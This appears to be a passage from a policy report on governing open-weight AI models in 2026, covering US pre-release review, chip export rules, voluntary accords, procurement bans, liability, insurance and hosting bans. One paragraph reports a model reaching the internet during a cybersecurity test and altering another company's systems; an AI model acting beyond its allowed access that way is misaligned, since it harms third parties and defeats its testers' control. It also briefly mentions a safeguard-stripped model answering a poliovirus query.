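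Measurements can inform a decision about acceptable risk, but people must still judge how much risk to accept. In May 2026 the White House was preparing an executive order on government testing of advanced models before release. The original plan gave the government 90 days for each review. The final order allowed 30, after concerns that the longer period could make American companies less competitive, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A laboratory could estimate how many additional dangerous abilities its testers would find in the extra 60 days. Whether finding them is worth a two-month delay depends on how people value safety, income and an advantage over China, and a standards committee has no mandate to make that choice for them.

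A standards committee also cannot decide who may pursue a capability. A standard can describe how to train a model safely, but anyone may read it and start training. Governments can withhold resources needed for training, such as chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the use of advanced chips in data centres that serve companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world.

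The rule requires a licence once a data centre gives such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

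If 760 of these chips each ran for a year at 40% of a maximum speed of about 10^15 operations per second, together they would perform roughly 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing abroad, without a licence, to train a substantial model each year. It could also use chips in China or improve a model it already has. The rule makes frontier training slower and more expensive for these companies, which is more than any standard can do, but does not prevent them from doing it.

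### The American review that left out open models

In the summer of 2026, the United States designed a voluntary review for advanced models that leaves out those whose release nobody can reverse. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding, based on classified tests, which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

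In early July, the US government was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who could use them in the United States and abroad.

Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August but did not publish it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. Nothing in it would restrict open models after release. The June order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so the exclusion of open models came from the framework.

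One practical argument for the exclusion is that the review depends on companies that want good relations with the US government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the review "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. If the review covered only American open models, those models would face a delay that their Chinese competitors would not. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared a few closed companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration also wanted more American open models.

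Users can remove an open model's safeguards, which is a reason to test the model without them, as a worst-case evaluation does, though others argue that it makes testing the safeguards pointless. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes a researcher who asked a Chinese open model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but it is unclear from the account whether the answer would have worked.

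MacCarthy objects to the exclusion mainly because a model can be just as dangerous whether or not its developer publishes the weights. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the framework as reported, that decision would have excluded version 1.2 from the review.

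The case for including open models is stronger. Nobody can recall open weights, so officials can prevent the harm only by reviewing a model before its release. Thirty days is a modest delay for a frontier model, and smaller projects would fall below the threshold. Including American models would still leave Kimi K3 untested, which is a reason to look for other ways to reach Chinese models. The Cato Institute's argument that government should not favour one kind of model also counts against exempting open ones.

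The administration soon seemed to have its own doubts about leaving out open models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they might add open models later. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the administration has not publicly confirmed the change.

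### Since October

American policy has since moved towards self-regulation. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The one-page document commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It has no formal enforcement mechanism.

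The Accord's signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which are absent from the EU's list. A short promise with no penalty is easier to sign than a detailed code that a regulator uses to judge compliance. The Accord also covers monitoring deployed models, which a developer cannot do once people run the weights on their own machines.

According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed in early December to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they will aim for a first compliance review by a board committee. Each company can apparently set its own minimum standards.

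The government's testing centre, CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In 2024 the NTIA recommended that the government standardise testing and auditing methods and, if appropriate, compel audits. Standardising tests is difficult if outsiders cannot read how the government runs them.

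Congress has been more active on open models, but has mostly focused on where they come from. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that had not become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on them. A clause in the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models associated with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

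### What can supply the missing force

A law can make a standard's requirements compulsory, but it may be hard to enforce against a foreign developer. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The AI Office can fine a foreign company that has offices or customers in Europe, but collecting a fine from a developer that gives its weights away and has no European assets would be much harder. If the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the developer doesn't need a representative in the EU, so the AI Office may have nobody in Europe to contact. Export law can affect a foreign developer more directly by restricting its access to chips, but only before it has trained the model.

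Procurement rules directly affect the company selling a model. If the Senate's clause became law, the Pentagon might be unable to buy Anysphere's coding model because it is built on Kimi, and Anysphere would have a reason to choose another base model. Moonshot would lose some influence but little income, since anyone can download its weights for free. Enforcing the clause would depend on developers honestly recording which models they built on, which a standard could help with. A ban based on nationality also gives a Chinese developer no reason to make its model safer, because no test result would lift the ban. Every developer would have a reason to improve safety if the purchasing rule instead accepted any model with good results in a worst-case evaluation.

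Liability law lets people who suffer harm claim compensation. Courts can use a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, even if the company never promised to follow it. The White House's task force is studying whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A patient harmed by a hospital's AI assistant could sue the hospital or the company that built the assistant. Suing a foreign developer is slower, and a judgment may be unenforceable in the developer's home country. In 2025, the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That would have put the cost on a company within reach of American courts.

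Insurers can give companies a financial reason to meet a standard. Suppose a company that runs an open model has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and that testing the model to a standard would halve that chance. The insurer's expected annual cost would fall from $100,000 to $50,000, so it could offer a discount of up to $50,000 or refuse to cover an untested model. To set such prices, insurers need records of past losses, which are scarce for models that companies run privately. Insurance also affects only those who buy it, and a foreign developer that publishes weights and faces no claims has little reason to do so.

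Hosting sites can require a test report before they accept a model, and cloud companies can refuse to rent computers for a model that failed its tests. These conditions affect a foreign developer that wants American or European users, though it can still post the model elsewhere. Providers of closed models can also make it harder to copy their models' abilities through distillation. In October 2026 Anthropic claimed that its new measures had cut by 90 to 99% the amount of model reasoning that outsiders could extract. If that is accurate, it could slow foreign developers that rely on distillation, whether or not they accept standards, but it would not make their models safer.

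Of these routes, only an agreement between states could put a Chinese developer under a duty that its own government enforces. In The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper propose a working group of American and Chinese experts that could develop shared standards for high-risk open models. They argue that open weights are a good subject for cooperation between two countries that distrust each other, because researchers anywhere can download a model and check it.

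That advantage begins only when the weights are public, which is too late to stop a dangerous release. To check a model before release, each country would have to trust the other's laboratories or let a third party in. Loke and Casper acknowledge that either side could also use safety rules against the other in the wider competition over technology. A modest first agreement could commit both governments to making their own developers run the same tests and publish the results with the weights, though it would not cover developers in other countries.

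### Whether banning a model from mainstream hosts is worthwhile

The usual objection to a ban is that it stops only law-abiding people. Tony Peng, a reporter quoted by MacCarthy, points out that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop legitimate companies but not bad actors abroad, who would still download the model.

MacCarthy replies that laws against guns and copyright infringement are useful even though some people break them. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run models on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all four companies. People would have to look for a banned model in the same places as stolen credit cards. He accepts that foreign facilities would remain a problem and wants international cooperation on them.

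His argument is strongest for models as large as GLM-5.3, which many people could run only on rented computers, and weaker for small models that fit on a laptop.

How much a ban achieves also depends on how many people it takes to cause the harm. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model, and a ban deters 900 of them. If each would have committed about the same amount of fraud, the total falls by 90%. But suppose each has an independent 1% chance of causing a single catastrophe. The chance that at least one succeeds is then:

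without the ban: 1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

with the ban: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The ban is worth having in both cases, but in the second it leaves a risk that few people would accept. Bans on mainstream hosts are therefore most useful against common crimes such as fraud. The decision made before release matters far more for harms that one capable person could cause.

A ban also takes away researchers' easy access to the model, and a government could use the same power against a model it dislikes for other reasons. A standard can help by defining the test a model has to fail before a ban applies, so that the developer can repeat the test and appeal. The law would have to provide the ban, the appeal and the court.

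### What falls on each side

The matters below start with those that a committee can settle in a document and end with those it has to leave to others.

| Matter | A standard's reach | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Which components and licences make a release open | Can specify | Someone to check the claim |
| How to run and report a worst-case evaluation | Can specify | Money and computing for the test |
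| What to record about a model's parents and changes | Can specify | Modifiers who fill in the record honestly |
| How models and tools exchange requests and permissions | Can specify | Servers that refuse requests without permission |
| Whether a developer takes part | Can only encourage | Law, purchasing rules or a host's conditions |
| Whether a host refuses a model that failed its tests | Can only encourage | Law, or the host's own policy |
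| Whether private users keep logs and install filters | Can only encourage | Liability, insurance or self-interest |
| How much risk is acceptable | Outside its reach | A decision by an accountable government |
| Who may develop a dangerous capability | Outside its reach | National law, export controls or a treaty |
| What happens to copies already downloaded | Outside its reach | Better defences against misuse |
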